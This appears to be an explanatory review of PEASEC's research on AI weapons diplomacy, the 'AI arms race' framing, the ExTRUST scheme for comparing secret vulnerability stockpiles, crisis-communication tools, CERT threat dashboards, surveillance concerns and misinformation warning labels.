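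In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia objected on the last night of bargaining to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were gone by 3:30 in the morning. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could focus on what it lacked.

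The second view seems more accurate. According to Diehl and Lambach, the parties affirmed in 2019 that people must exercise responsibility and control throughout such a weapon's life cycle. Seven years later, they still have not agreed on what that control consists of, a question Riebe and colleagues found unresolved in the 2018 documents.

### Is there an AI arms race?

A government that fears falling behind a rival has little reason to accept limits on its weapons, and politicians in several countries have described AI as an arms race. In an arms race, as the term is usually defined, states build up their military equipment in response to one another at an accelerating pace. Diehl and Lambach argued in 2022 that competition over AI did not fit this definition because private companies led the research, AI was at most a component of a weapon, and military spending on it was far too low.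 They thought a real arms race was possible in autonomous weapons, however. They also accepted that a superintelligent AI could set one off, but considered that a distant prospect. That possibility is harder to set aside now than it was when they wrote, shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

Diehl and Lambach, who were both at Goethe University Frankfurt, then worked with Schmid and Reuter on a larger study, *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, published in *Geopolitics* in 2025. It analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU, and proposed the term "geopolitical innovation race" for AI competition in which states seek technological supremacy while their firms and researchers still cooperate. Reuter and Schmid also used the concept in their chapter of the 2025 *CNTR Monitor*.

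Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (The Dangerous Image of the "AI Arms Race"), summarise the results under four features, beginning with the payoffs. In an arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss. The governments wavered between this view and the idea that everyone can gain from cooperation. US strategists mostly focused on staying ahead. EU officials had more confidence in common standards and fair competition, but said they would respond if others threatened European values.

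In an arms race, states act as single units, but the three governments presented themselves as organisers of networks of companies, universities and public agencies. The EU grouped its networks by research theme, while the United States and China built up regional centres. All three played down how much they depended on partners abroad.

Their motives were also mixed. US officials treated security and economic growth as linked. Chinese officials wanted both global leadership and the economic benefits they expected from merging civilian and military development. AI had become a status symbol too, which helped researchers and companies get public money by appealing to national pride.

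Finally, the governments seldom imagined AI as a weapon. One Chinese document mentions "killer bees", and some US authors wrote about AI-enhanced military capabilities. More often, officials described AI as a key technology that would bring social change in the EU, economic transformation in China and growth in the United States. Schmid and colleagues found that governments deliberately kept the meaning of AI open. This allows a ministry to present almost any project as part of the race.

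Schmid also wrote a 2024 article with Bao-Chau Pham and Anna-Katharina Ferl that connects governments' visions of AI with trust and "ontological security", an international relations term for a stable sense of one's own identity.

The group's main advice is to stop calling AI competition an arms race. Schmid and colleagues argue that the metaphor encourages governments to put speed before safety and ethics, and leaves little room for optimism about arms control for autonomous weapons. They favor stronger international standards and regulation, which could soften the rivalry. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a Cambridge anthology, brings together other critics of the metaphor, including the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono.

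The evidence for this advice has two weaknesses. First, strategy papers show how governments want to talk about AI, and a government can praise cooperation while preparing to cut off a rival. The papers also cannot show that the metaphor itself makes officials act more recklessly. Second, the government papers that Schmid and colleagues cite in their summary date from 2017 to 2021, before the US restrictions on AI chips. The researchers note that the American state and industry have moved closer together since 2025. Even in the older material, according to PEASEC, governments rarely used their opportunities for cross-border cooperation.

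Späth challenges the idea of an innovation race most directly. He argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because the better models, the most computing power and the concentration of talent help decide which of them dominates the world. Every other state can get AI that is good enough without building the most advanced models itself, so it is in a different contest. On this view, the innovation race describes Europe's position fairly well but understates what is at stake between the United States and China.

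The group could reply with Späth's own finding that open-source models have consistently closed the gap to the most advanced ones within months. If a lead lasts only months, it is unclear what would count as winning the race, and a government that believes the race can be won may take risks for a victory it cannot keep. Schmid and colleagues also never denied that the race could produce winners and losers.

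This reply counters the idea of a final victory, but not all of Späth's case. He expects the catching up to last only "for now", since the leading firms are trying to stop others from copying their models. A few months can also matter a great deal in a war. The group is right that "arms race" is a poor name for competition over AI as a whole. But Diehl and Lambach's older distinction is more useful for military AI in the United States and China, because it allows for an arms race in the part of the field where one is most likely.

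### Why code is hard to control

AI could also help verify arms control agreements by evaluating large amounts of data, according to PEASEC's announcement of the 2025 *CNTR Monitor*. But inspectors first need something to observe, and they can observe very little about cyberweapons.

An inspector can count missiles and watch a state destroy them, but code is easy to copy, so a state that deletes a cyberweapon in front of witnesses may have another copy elsewhere. A missile still works after an inspection, whereas anyone who sees how a cyberweapon works can use it or warn the manufacturer of the targeted product, who will repair the flaw. Attackers are also hard to identify, because investigators may trace the traffic to a computer that the attacker had taken over from someone else.

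Reinhold's doctoral thesis adapts methods from other parts of computer science to these problems. Reinhold developed a way to classify cyberweapons by features that experts can measure, and a way for states to jointly reduce their stockpiles of software flaws. A third method would let a state plausibly show that it had no part in a cyber conflict. A state under suspicion could then calm a crisis without anyone having to identify the attacker, which avoids much of the difficulty of attribution.

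### How ExTRUST compares secret stockpiles

The proposal for reducing stocks is called ExTRUST. Reinhold, Kühn and Reuter designed it with two TU Darmstadt cryptographers, and it won an award from the CROSSING programme in 2022, according to CROSSING's *Arms Control in Cyberspace*. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger of keeping flaws secret with EternalBlue, a US intelligence tool that criminals used to attack computers around the world after it leaked in 2017.

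The researchers assume that several states are often keeping the same security flaw secret without knowing that the others have found it too. Such a flaw is less useful than each state thinks, because a rival may already have protected itself or may be using the flaw too. If the states knew they shared a flaw, they would have more reason to report it and get it repaired, but no state will show a rival its list of flaws to find out.

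Suppose that Northland secretly holds flaws in a mail server, a router and a phone. Southland holds the same router flaw and one in a controller for power stations. They could compare their lists as follows:

1. Each state describes its flaws in a fixed format: the affected product, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function in the code.
2. A hash function turns each description into a string of fixed length. The same description always produces the same string, and nobody can calculate the description from it.
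3. The states agree on a list length, in this case three. Southland has only two flaws, so it adds a random string that will not match anything.
4. For each string, the state chooses two random keys, one for a match and one for no match. For the router, Northland chooses 87 for a match and 41 for no match. (Real keys are far longer.)
5. The states' computers compare the lists by secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that calculates a result from several secret inputs without showing them to the other parties.
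6. The result contains the number 87. Northland knows that this means a match for the router. Southland cannot interpret the number, but finds its own key for the same match.
7. Each government decides whether to report the router flaw to the manufacturer.

Southland has not learned that Northland holds flaws in the mail server and the phone, and Northland has not learned that Southland holds one in the controller. If more than two states take part, a match does not reveal which of the others holds the flaw.

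The computation in step 5 is necessary because hashing alone is too weak. In an earlier prototype, the researchers put the hashed descriptions on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter. But each state had a copy of the whole list, so it could invent plausible descriptions, hash them and look for matches without the other states noticing.

Reinhold and colleagues estimated how long the comparison would take on five servers, using a random calculation of the same size in its place. Five states with up to 500 flaws each would need about 31 minutes. Fifteen states with up to 1,000 flaws each would need more than eight hours, because the work grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Both times are short enough for governments that compare their lists once a week.

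The secrecy is not quite complete. Northland also learns that the mail server flaw is not on Southland's list. This is valuable intelligence and may persuade Northland to keep the flaw longer. In the researchers' design, the longest list sets the common length, so Southland could also work out that Northland has three flaws. The two states could avoid this by agreeing on a longer common length.

Cheating is a more serious problem. The cryptography protects the calculation, but it cannot make a state submit an honest list. Northland could leave out its best flaws, or enter a flaw that it only suspects Southland of having. A match would confirm the suspicion, and might make Southland give up a weapon that Northland never had. Northland could also use the router flaw immediately, before Southland has it repaired. Reinhold and colleagues accept that arms control has always involved grey areas,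 and expect states to follow the rules because they want safer systems at home, which is optimistic for a system designed for rivals that do not trust each other.

The method also depends on two teams of experts independently describing a flaw in exactly the same way. If one team chooses a broad type of weakness and the other a narrower one, the strings will differ completely and the method will miss the match. More detailed descriptions make missed matches more likely, while vaguer ones can produce a match between two different flaws. The researchers prefer missed matches to false ones, because a state that gave up a unique weapon by mistake would soon leave. They recommend testing whether experts independently produce matching descriptions. Until someone does, it is hard to know how many shared flaws ExTRUST would find.

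Even a perfect match may not lead to a repair. Northland might keep the router flaw to use against a third country, particularly if Southland is an ally. All the participating states also have to cooperate in each comparison, although the researchers originally wanted any state to be able to run one alone. ExTRUST therefore requires some political goodwill from the start, and it best suits states that already want to disarm a little but are afraid to go first.

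The surge in flaws found by AI in 2026 supports the system's assumption that states' secret stockpiles overlap, because states with similar AI tools will probably find more of the same flaws. But AI also makes it much easier for states to replace a flaw they have given up, so repairing the shared flaws may no longer shrink the stockpiles as the system assumes.

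## What has it found about crises, cyber defence and public attitudes?

Much of PEASEC's work concerns threats to civilians, such as floods, power cuts, false information online, and the attacks on hospitals, town halls and ordinary users that follow when states keep software flaws secret. The people who respond to these problems usually have more messages than they can read and too little time to check them. The group builds tools to help them and studies whether people would trust the results.

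### Communication in a disaster

During the 2013 floods in central Europe, volunteers organised much of their help through Facebook groups, often independently of the emergency services. Reuter and his colleagues at Siegen interviewed moderators of such groups. They then built XHELP, a program for finding and posting messages on several social networks at once, and evaluated it with 20 users, according to PEASEC. In another Siegen project, on emergency services, Thomas Ludwig, Reuter and Volkmar Pipek found that people at the scene posted useful information, but it was very hard to pick out from everything else.

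The chair has also studied internet outages. Janzen, Putz and colleagues (2025) asked 857 adult smartphone users in large German cities about a future mobile network that would keep working inside a cut-off area. In some scenarios, they preferred general-purpose apps to special crisis apps. The participants were only imagining an outage, but the result makes sense, since few people want to learn a new app during an emergency. Network operators should therefore make sure that familiar kinds of apps work without an outside connection.

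Steffen Haesler's 2026 dissertation is about neighbourhoods that organise their own help. According to PEASEC, he found that decentralised networks let neighbours keep working together during a disruption. Devices in these networks store messages and pass them on when they can.

Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025) tested how far people would let a smart home respond to a danger by itself. In a laboratory, 48 participants received warnings at three levels of automation, and the researchers later interviewed 16 people about unwanted reactions. Participants generally preferred more automation during a warning than they would otherwise accept, but false alarms could make them distrust the system or feel they had lost control of their home.

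### Farms and subsea cables

Farmers use software to plan fertiliser and supply their machines with data, so a failed connection can interrupt their work. Kuntke, Kaufhold and colleagues (2023) designed GeoBox, a farm management system that stores data locally and works offline. They held focus groups with 57 participants in 2017 and 2019, and 16 practitioners evaluated the result. PEASEC's *Definition und ausgewählte Publikationen* lists privacy, stability and offline use among the needs the study identified. The farmers also needed icons and terms that were easy to understand.

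The group also studies subsea cables, which carry most internet traffic between continents. In 2026, news organisations drew on its research in covering tensions around cables in the Strait of Hormuz. According to PEASEC, Jonas Franken argued at a workshop that year for a "level-headed and context-aware" German cable policy. This is sensible general advice, because anchors and fishing gear often damage cables, and a government that assumes sabotage could start a dispute over an accident. It does not settle how much Germany should spend on patrols, repair ships or spare cables.

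### Sorting crisis posts with few examples

When a river floods a town, thousands of people may post about it. Emergency services need to find posts such as "Two people on the roof in Mill Street" among messages of sympathy such as "thinking of everyone in Mill Street". They could use a text classifier, a program that learns to sort text from examples people have already labelled, to discard irrelevant posts and find eyewitness reports.

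Labelling takes too long to do once a flood has begun. Examples from an earlier disaster may not fit either, since people describe a chemical leak differently from a flood. *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that small or unusual emergencies may not even produce enough posts to label.

One of the group's remedies is data augmentation, creating artificial training examples from real ones. A program might turn "the bridge is flooded" into "the bridge is under water" and keep the label. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2023) reviewed more than 100 such methods for text and sorted them into 12 groups. The method can fail if a small change reverses the meaning, as in "the bridge is no longer flooded". It also cannot add information missing from the original examples, so rewording flood posts will not help a classifier much with posts about a chemical leak.

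Another remedy is to choose more carefully which posts people label. In active learning, a program usually picks the examples that should improve the classifier most, such as those it classifies with the least confidence. These choices are unreliable when the classifier has had almost no training, which researchers call the cold-start problem. In *ActiveLLM*, Bayer and Reuter (2024) avoid this problem by using a large language model such as GPT-4 to choose the posts. A person labels them, and a smaller language model from the BERT family learns from the labels.

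BERT classifiers performed significantly better with this selection than with traditional active learning. They also outperformed SetFit, a method designed for learning from a few examples. In the final version, which Bayer and Reuter published with Justin Lutz in 2026, ActiveLLM also improved the results of SetFit and two similar methods.

A classifier trained on well-chosen examples can still rely on misleading words. If "fire" appears in most of the emergency posts, the program may treat "this song is fire" as an emergency. Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) developed XAI-Attack, which identifies words that led a model to make mistakes, builds new test sentences around them and uses these to retrain the model. Accuracy on tests designed to fool the model rose by up to 23 percentage points.

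The shortage of labelled examples has since become less of a problem, because language models can sort posts from written instructions alone. *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models* (McDaniel, Scheele and Liu, 2024) tested how well three commercial models, given no labelled examples, could decide whether a tweet was informative and which of 16 humanitarian categories it fitted. Naming the disaster helped the models choose a category, but generally not judge whether a tweet was informative.

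*Detecting Actionable Requests and Offers on Social Media During Crises Using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which the instructions define requests for help, offers of help and other posts. These categories are closer to what a rescue coordinator needs, although some posts are both a request and an offer.

A small classifier still has advantages for an emergency service. It can process many posts cheaply on the service's own computers, so nobody has to send personal messages to a commercial provider. ActiveLLM suits this use because it needs the large model only to choose the training examples. People still have to label those examples, so a service would do better to prepare the classifier before a disaster.

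### CYWARN and Germany's emergency response teams

A computer emergency response team (CERT) warns of IT security incidents and responds to them. Germany's 16 states have 13 CERTs between them, and the federal administration has another. For *The Impact of Organizational Structure and Technology Use on Collaborative Practices*, Riebe, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021) interviewed 15 people and analysed 25 documents to find out how these teams cooperate. They approached all 14 CERTs, but only six took part. The teams differed in resources and structure, and the researchers recommended common data formats and more automation.

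CYWARN, which ran from 2020 to 2024 with funding from the federal research ministry, attempted to build such automation. PEASEC worked with the University of Duisburg-Essen and Hesse's state cybersecurity centre, according to *CYWARN* (Kaufhold, Riebe and colleagues, 2021). Kaufhold, Riebe and colleagues (2024) reported the main results in *‘We Do Not Have the Capacity to Monitor All Media’*, which won a CHI award. They interviewed 25 people from twelve organisations, including nine CERTs.

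Staff described checking manufacturers' websites by hand every day, which could take up to two hours. Manufacturers publish their notices in different formats and often change them. Several sources report the same flaw, and one interviewee called the resulting duplicates "an unsolved problem in the CERT community". Once a team had identified a threat, someone still had to write a warning that non-experts would understand and wait for several superiors to approve it.

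The CYWARN dashboard brings these tasks together. If a company announces a serious flaw in its web browser, for example, the dashboard collects the announcement, the entry in a public database of software flaws, technical traces of attacks and posts from social media. It converts everything into a common format and removes duplicates. An analyst can then filter the results by product or severity, or search all the sources at once.

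CYWARN then ranks flaws by their general severity, the organisation's circumstances and how the threat develops over time. Flaw databases usually start with a general severity score, which does not reflect whether a particular organisation uses the product. The analyst checks the original sources through links, then fills in a template to produce a warning for authorities, companies or citizens. The dashboard can send the warning by email or post it on social media.

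Twenty-five people tried versions of the dashboard, and all of them welcomed having the main sources in one place. Some found the amount of information overwhelming, although the dashboard was meant to solve that problem. One said that only half a staff position was available to monitor it. Participants also wanted the dashboard to connect related items from different sources, but it could only search all the sources at once.

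These trials are good evidence of what CERT staff want, but weak evidence that the dashboard improves their work. Three of the 25 testers were researchers, and 22 explored the program freely instead of completing set tasks, so there was no common measure of speed or accuracy. Kaufhold and colleagues say they have validated the technology only in a laboratory. They did not finish the credibility scoring or the approval system, and they did not evaluate the ranking method in the paper. The number of flaws found by AI surged in 2026, so good ranking is more important now than it was during the interviews.

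Other projects at the chair deal with the material such a dashboard would use. CySecBERT (2024) is a version of BERT trained on cybersecurity texts, which contain technical terms that general models can handle poorly. Bayer, Kühn and colleagues compared it with other models on 15 tasks, and it performed best on those specific to cybersecurity.

Kühn, Wittorf and Reuter (2024) looked for threat information on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. They found relevant material in 88% of the 72 marketplaces and 53% of the 65 forums they examined by hand. But many sites required a login or a test to keep out automated programs. The researchers recommend the dark web as a specialised source when the ordinary web is not enough.

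### Working with AI agents

Analysts using the dashboard make the judgements themselves. HAICC, an ATHENE project running from 2026 to 2029, will test closer collaboration, with experts and AI agents working on a problem over several rounds. Iryna Gurevych coordinates the project, and PEASEC is one of nine participating groups at TU Darmstadt. PEASEC reports that its member Jan Henri Beyer is working on the framework for this collaboration. The test cases include analysing software flaws and system logs (ATHENE, 2026).

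The project is partly a response to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without question. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) compares two focus groups, one of which had help from a language model. The model made routine decisions more accurate and consistent, but it also made participants' judgements more alike, and some participants, especially the less resilient, relied on it too much. With only two groups, the study is exploratory, but it shows why average accuracy is not a sufficient test, since people who follow the same model will also make the same mistakes.

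TU Darmstadt's *Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes people and agents as "equal partners" but leaves the experts responsible for evaluating the results. Experts can't do this properly if they have to review more findings than anyone can read. They might approve findings by reflex, as weapon operators might approve targets.

The CYWARN interviews also suggest that pressure to follow a machine can come from superiors. One CERT employee said it would be impossible to tell a state secretary that a flaw with a high severity score was not that serious. A better interface will not help an expert who is not allowed to disagree with the score. HAICC has not yet published results on this. The team plans to develop a benchmark and release its framework as software, according to TU Darmstadt's *Human-AI Collaboration for Cybersecurity*.

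### Could the same tools serve surveillance?

A program that searches public posts for news of a software flaw can also search them for the names of protesters. This makes open-source intelligence a dual-use technology, even if its first users are computer emergency response teams (CERTs). People who post in public have not necessarily agreed to let an authority collect, combine and store what they write.

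PEASEC has also studied people endangered by surveillance. Guntrum and Reuter (2025) conducted 92 interviews with activists from seven countries, including Myanmar, Cameroon and Colombia. Many took simple precautions, such as not sharing their location in real time, but made little use of specialised privacy tools. Some tools also carried risks. A VPN, which hides a user's internet traffic, can protect an activist in one country but be grounds for prosecution in another.

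Riebe, Biselli and colleagues (2023) asked 1,093 people in a representative German survey about authorities' use of open-source intelligence for cybersecurity. Respondents were more likely to accept it if they felt more threatened by cyberattacks or saw more need for such monitoring, and less likely if they had greater privacy concerns. Because the survey measured these attitudes at the same time, it does not show that frightening people would make them accept surveillance. The results suggest that acceptance depends on a specific purpose, and authorities should not treat it as permission to monitor posts for other reasons.

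The CERT interviews showed the same conflict from the analysts' side. Staff wanted more automation to keep up with social media, but one said they needed a legal basis first. The rules on monitoring also differ between German states. Kaufhold and colleagues therefore let the operator choose which accompanying data to collect, set a date for deletion and switch off sources the law does not allow. Riebe and colleagues recommend anonymising data and telling the public what the systems gather.

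These measures can prevent a law-abiding CERT from collecting more than it needs. They do much less against an agency that wants to follow individuals, because the operator controls the settings. Reuter's proposal to exclude harmful uses in the code has the same weakness. Only transparency lets outsiders notice a change of purpose, and only if someone independent can inspect the system.

Kaufhold and colleagues are considering releasing the dashboard as open source after further tests. This would help CERTs with small budgets, but it would also let anyone remove the restrictions. The added danger is probably modest, since the dashboard mostly uses ordinary methods of collecting and searching posts. Software that reliably linked anonymous accounts to real people would be much more dangerous.

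### What Germans think about cyber threats

Public confidence matters because the authorities would operate these tools. Kaufhold, Bäumler and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of 1,093 people in Germany in 2021, 1,011 in 2023 and 1,004 in 2024. Many were well aware of cyber threats, but many also felt poorly informed about how to cope with an attack and had little confidence that the security authorities could protect citizens and infrastructure. The answers changed little between 2021 and 2024, despite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Practical instructions on what to do would therefore be more useful than further warnings.

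The chair has found that better explanations can change what people do about privacy. Biselli, Utz and Reuter (2024) tested three cookie banners on 157 people. Participants accepted fewer cookies with a new explanatory banner than with the website's own, and fewer still when the explanation matched their knowledge of privacy.

Explanations help less when people doubt that anyone will act. In CYLENCE, another federally funded project, Bäumler, Bader and colleagues (2025) held eight focus groups with 47 young people about reporting hateful posts. Participants were discouraged from reporting because platforms enforced their rules poorly and gave little feedback. Few knew about Germany's independent reporting centres, and participants saw reporting there as time-consuming. Fifteen staff members at these centres told Bäumler, Riebe and colleagues (2025) that they face repetitive work and psychological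 strain.

### Do warnings about misinformation work?

Warning labels on social media also depend on trust, and most studies test them under ideal conditions in which every label is correct. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026), in *From TikTok to Telegram*, tested what happens when some are wrong. They recruited 1,004 people in the United States and showed each of them 18 posts, nine accurate and nine false, in a simulation of TikTok, Telegram or X. Participants rated how accurate each post was and whether they would share it. The researchers compared five measures with control groups that saw none:

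| Measure | What participants saw | Change in accuracy ratings if flawless |
|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-check | A note from fact-checkers below the post | Significant improvement |
| Indicators | A list of suspicious features, such as dramatic music | Significant improvement |
| Community note | A note from other users below the post | Weaker improvement |
| Accuracy prompt | A question about how accurate the post was | No significant improvement reported |
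| Inoculation | A video about manipulation, shown before the posts | No significant improvement reported |

The platform made little difference. None of the measures, even without errors, significantly reduced people's intention to share false posts. Participants found fact-checks, community notes and indicators more helpful than accuracy prompts, but also more annoying.

The researchers then introduced errors into every measure except inoculation. Of the 18 posts, three false ones lacked a proper warning and two accurate ones received one. None of the measures now had a significant effect on accuracy ratings. In an interview for ATHENE's *New study* (2026), Hartwig concluded that such measures build trust only if the labels seem entirely accurate to users.

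That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. An error rate of 28% is very high, and Hartwig and colleagues acknowledge that recent detection systems make fewer errors and that professional fact-checkers probably do too. The study cannot show whether labels would still work at an error rate of 2% or 5%. Lost trust may also explain only part of the result, since a third of the false posts lacked a warning. With about 33 people in each of the 30 groups, a small remaining effect would have been hard to detect.

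The study still gives platforms a good reason to measure labelling errors before they introduce labels widely. Users may also need help understanding that labels can be wrong. In an earlier study by Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2024), 39 teenagers aged 13 to 16 liked a TikTok tool that explained its warnings, but only partly understood what it could not do.

Biselli, Hartwig and Reuter (2025) had more success in reducing sharing. In their experiment with 396 people, those who received prompts matched to their psychological traits, such as how much they enjoy thinking through a problem, shared less misinformation than those who received general prompts or none, although the effect was limited. But a platform would need a psychological profile of each user to do the same, which is the kind of data that PEASEC's privacy research helps people protect.

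Hartwig told ATHENE that platforms have their own interests and may not adopt the findings. Her team has therefore built a simple demonstration app that lets users forward a TikTok video for assessment. The app doesn't need a platform's cooperation, but it reaches only people who already suspect a video may be false. The team next wants to work with older people, whom Hartwig considers particularly vulnerable to disinformation.
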